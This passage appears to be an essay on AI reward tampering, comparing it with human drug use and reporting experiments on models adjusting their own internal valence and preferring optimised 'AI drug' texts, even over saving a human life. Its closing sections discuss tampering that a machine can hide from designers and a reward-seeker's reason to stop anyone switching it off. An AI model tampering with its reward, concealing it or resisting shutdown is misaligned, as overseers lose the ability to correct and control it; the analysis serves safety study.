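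In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether the model OLMo-2-32B would give itself something more like pleasure. They shifted its internal activity towards patterns associated with good or bad feelings, then gave it one tool to apply the shift and another to remove it, without telling it what the shift did. The model removed the strongest negative shift on about 35% of turns, compared with about 7% for random shifts. But it gave itself the strongest positive shift in only 13.5% of conversations, about the same as the 10% in which it used the tool when it had experienced no shift.

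In this test, the model behaved more like a patient who wants relief than someone looking for a high. Similarly, Berridge and Kringelbach think some brain electrodes relieve distress even if few cause pleasure. But using the tools didn't train the model, so the shift was not a reward signal in the sense that matters for wireheading. The results also don't show that the model felt anything.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) describes "AI drugs", which are texts and images that researchers optimised until models strongly preferred them. One text lists sunlight, fresh bread and the company of friends. In contrived hypothetical choices, models picked such a text over saving a human life, but that preference does not amount to addiction. To justify calling these inputs drugs, researchers would need to show that models keep seeking them even when doing so means giving up things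 they otherwise pursue.

### Where the analogy with people breaks down

Human drug use has limits that a machine's tampering with its reward need not have. Tolerance weakens the effects of many drugs, and heavy users get ill, run out of money or fall asleep. If a machine's reward is a number in its memory, that number can stay at its maximum indefinitely. Designers could make the reward for repeated tampering shrink, but the satiation experiment suggests that even capping the total reward may not be enough to limit tampering.

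Machines also have no family or colleagues to disapprove of them. Designers can supply penalties instead, and these could be quicker and more certain than any judge's. The 0.1 penalty worked partly because it followed every press, but the designer knew exactly which action to penalise. Penalties are much less useful against tampering that nobody has thought of or that the machine can hide.

A language model in everyday use may also differ from people because its training has often stopped. A first dose of a drug can make a person want it more, but if using a tool doesn't change the model, a first use can't strengthen the model's tendency to use it. A system that keeps learning during use would lack this protection.

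The difference in discounting may matter most, because designers choose a machine's discount rate. In the satiation experiment, each step of delay reduced a reward's value by 1%, so a reward 100 steps away counted for about 37% of its full value. A designer could easily raise the 37% to 90%.

Patience usually gives people a reason to decline a drug, but it can't be relied on to keep a machine from tampering with its reward signal. If tampering does the machine no later harm, a patient reward-seeker has more reason to tamper than an impatient one, because it counts all the reward it could collect afterwards. It would also have more reason to stop anyone from switching it off.
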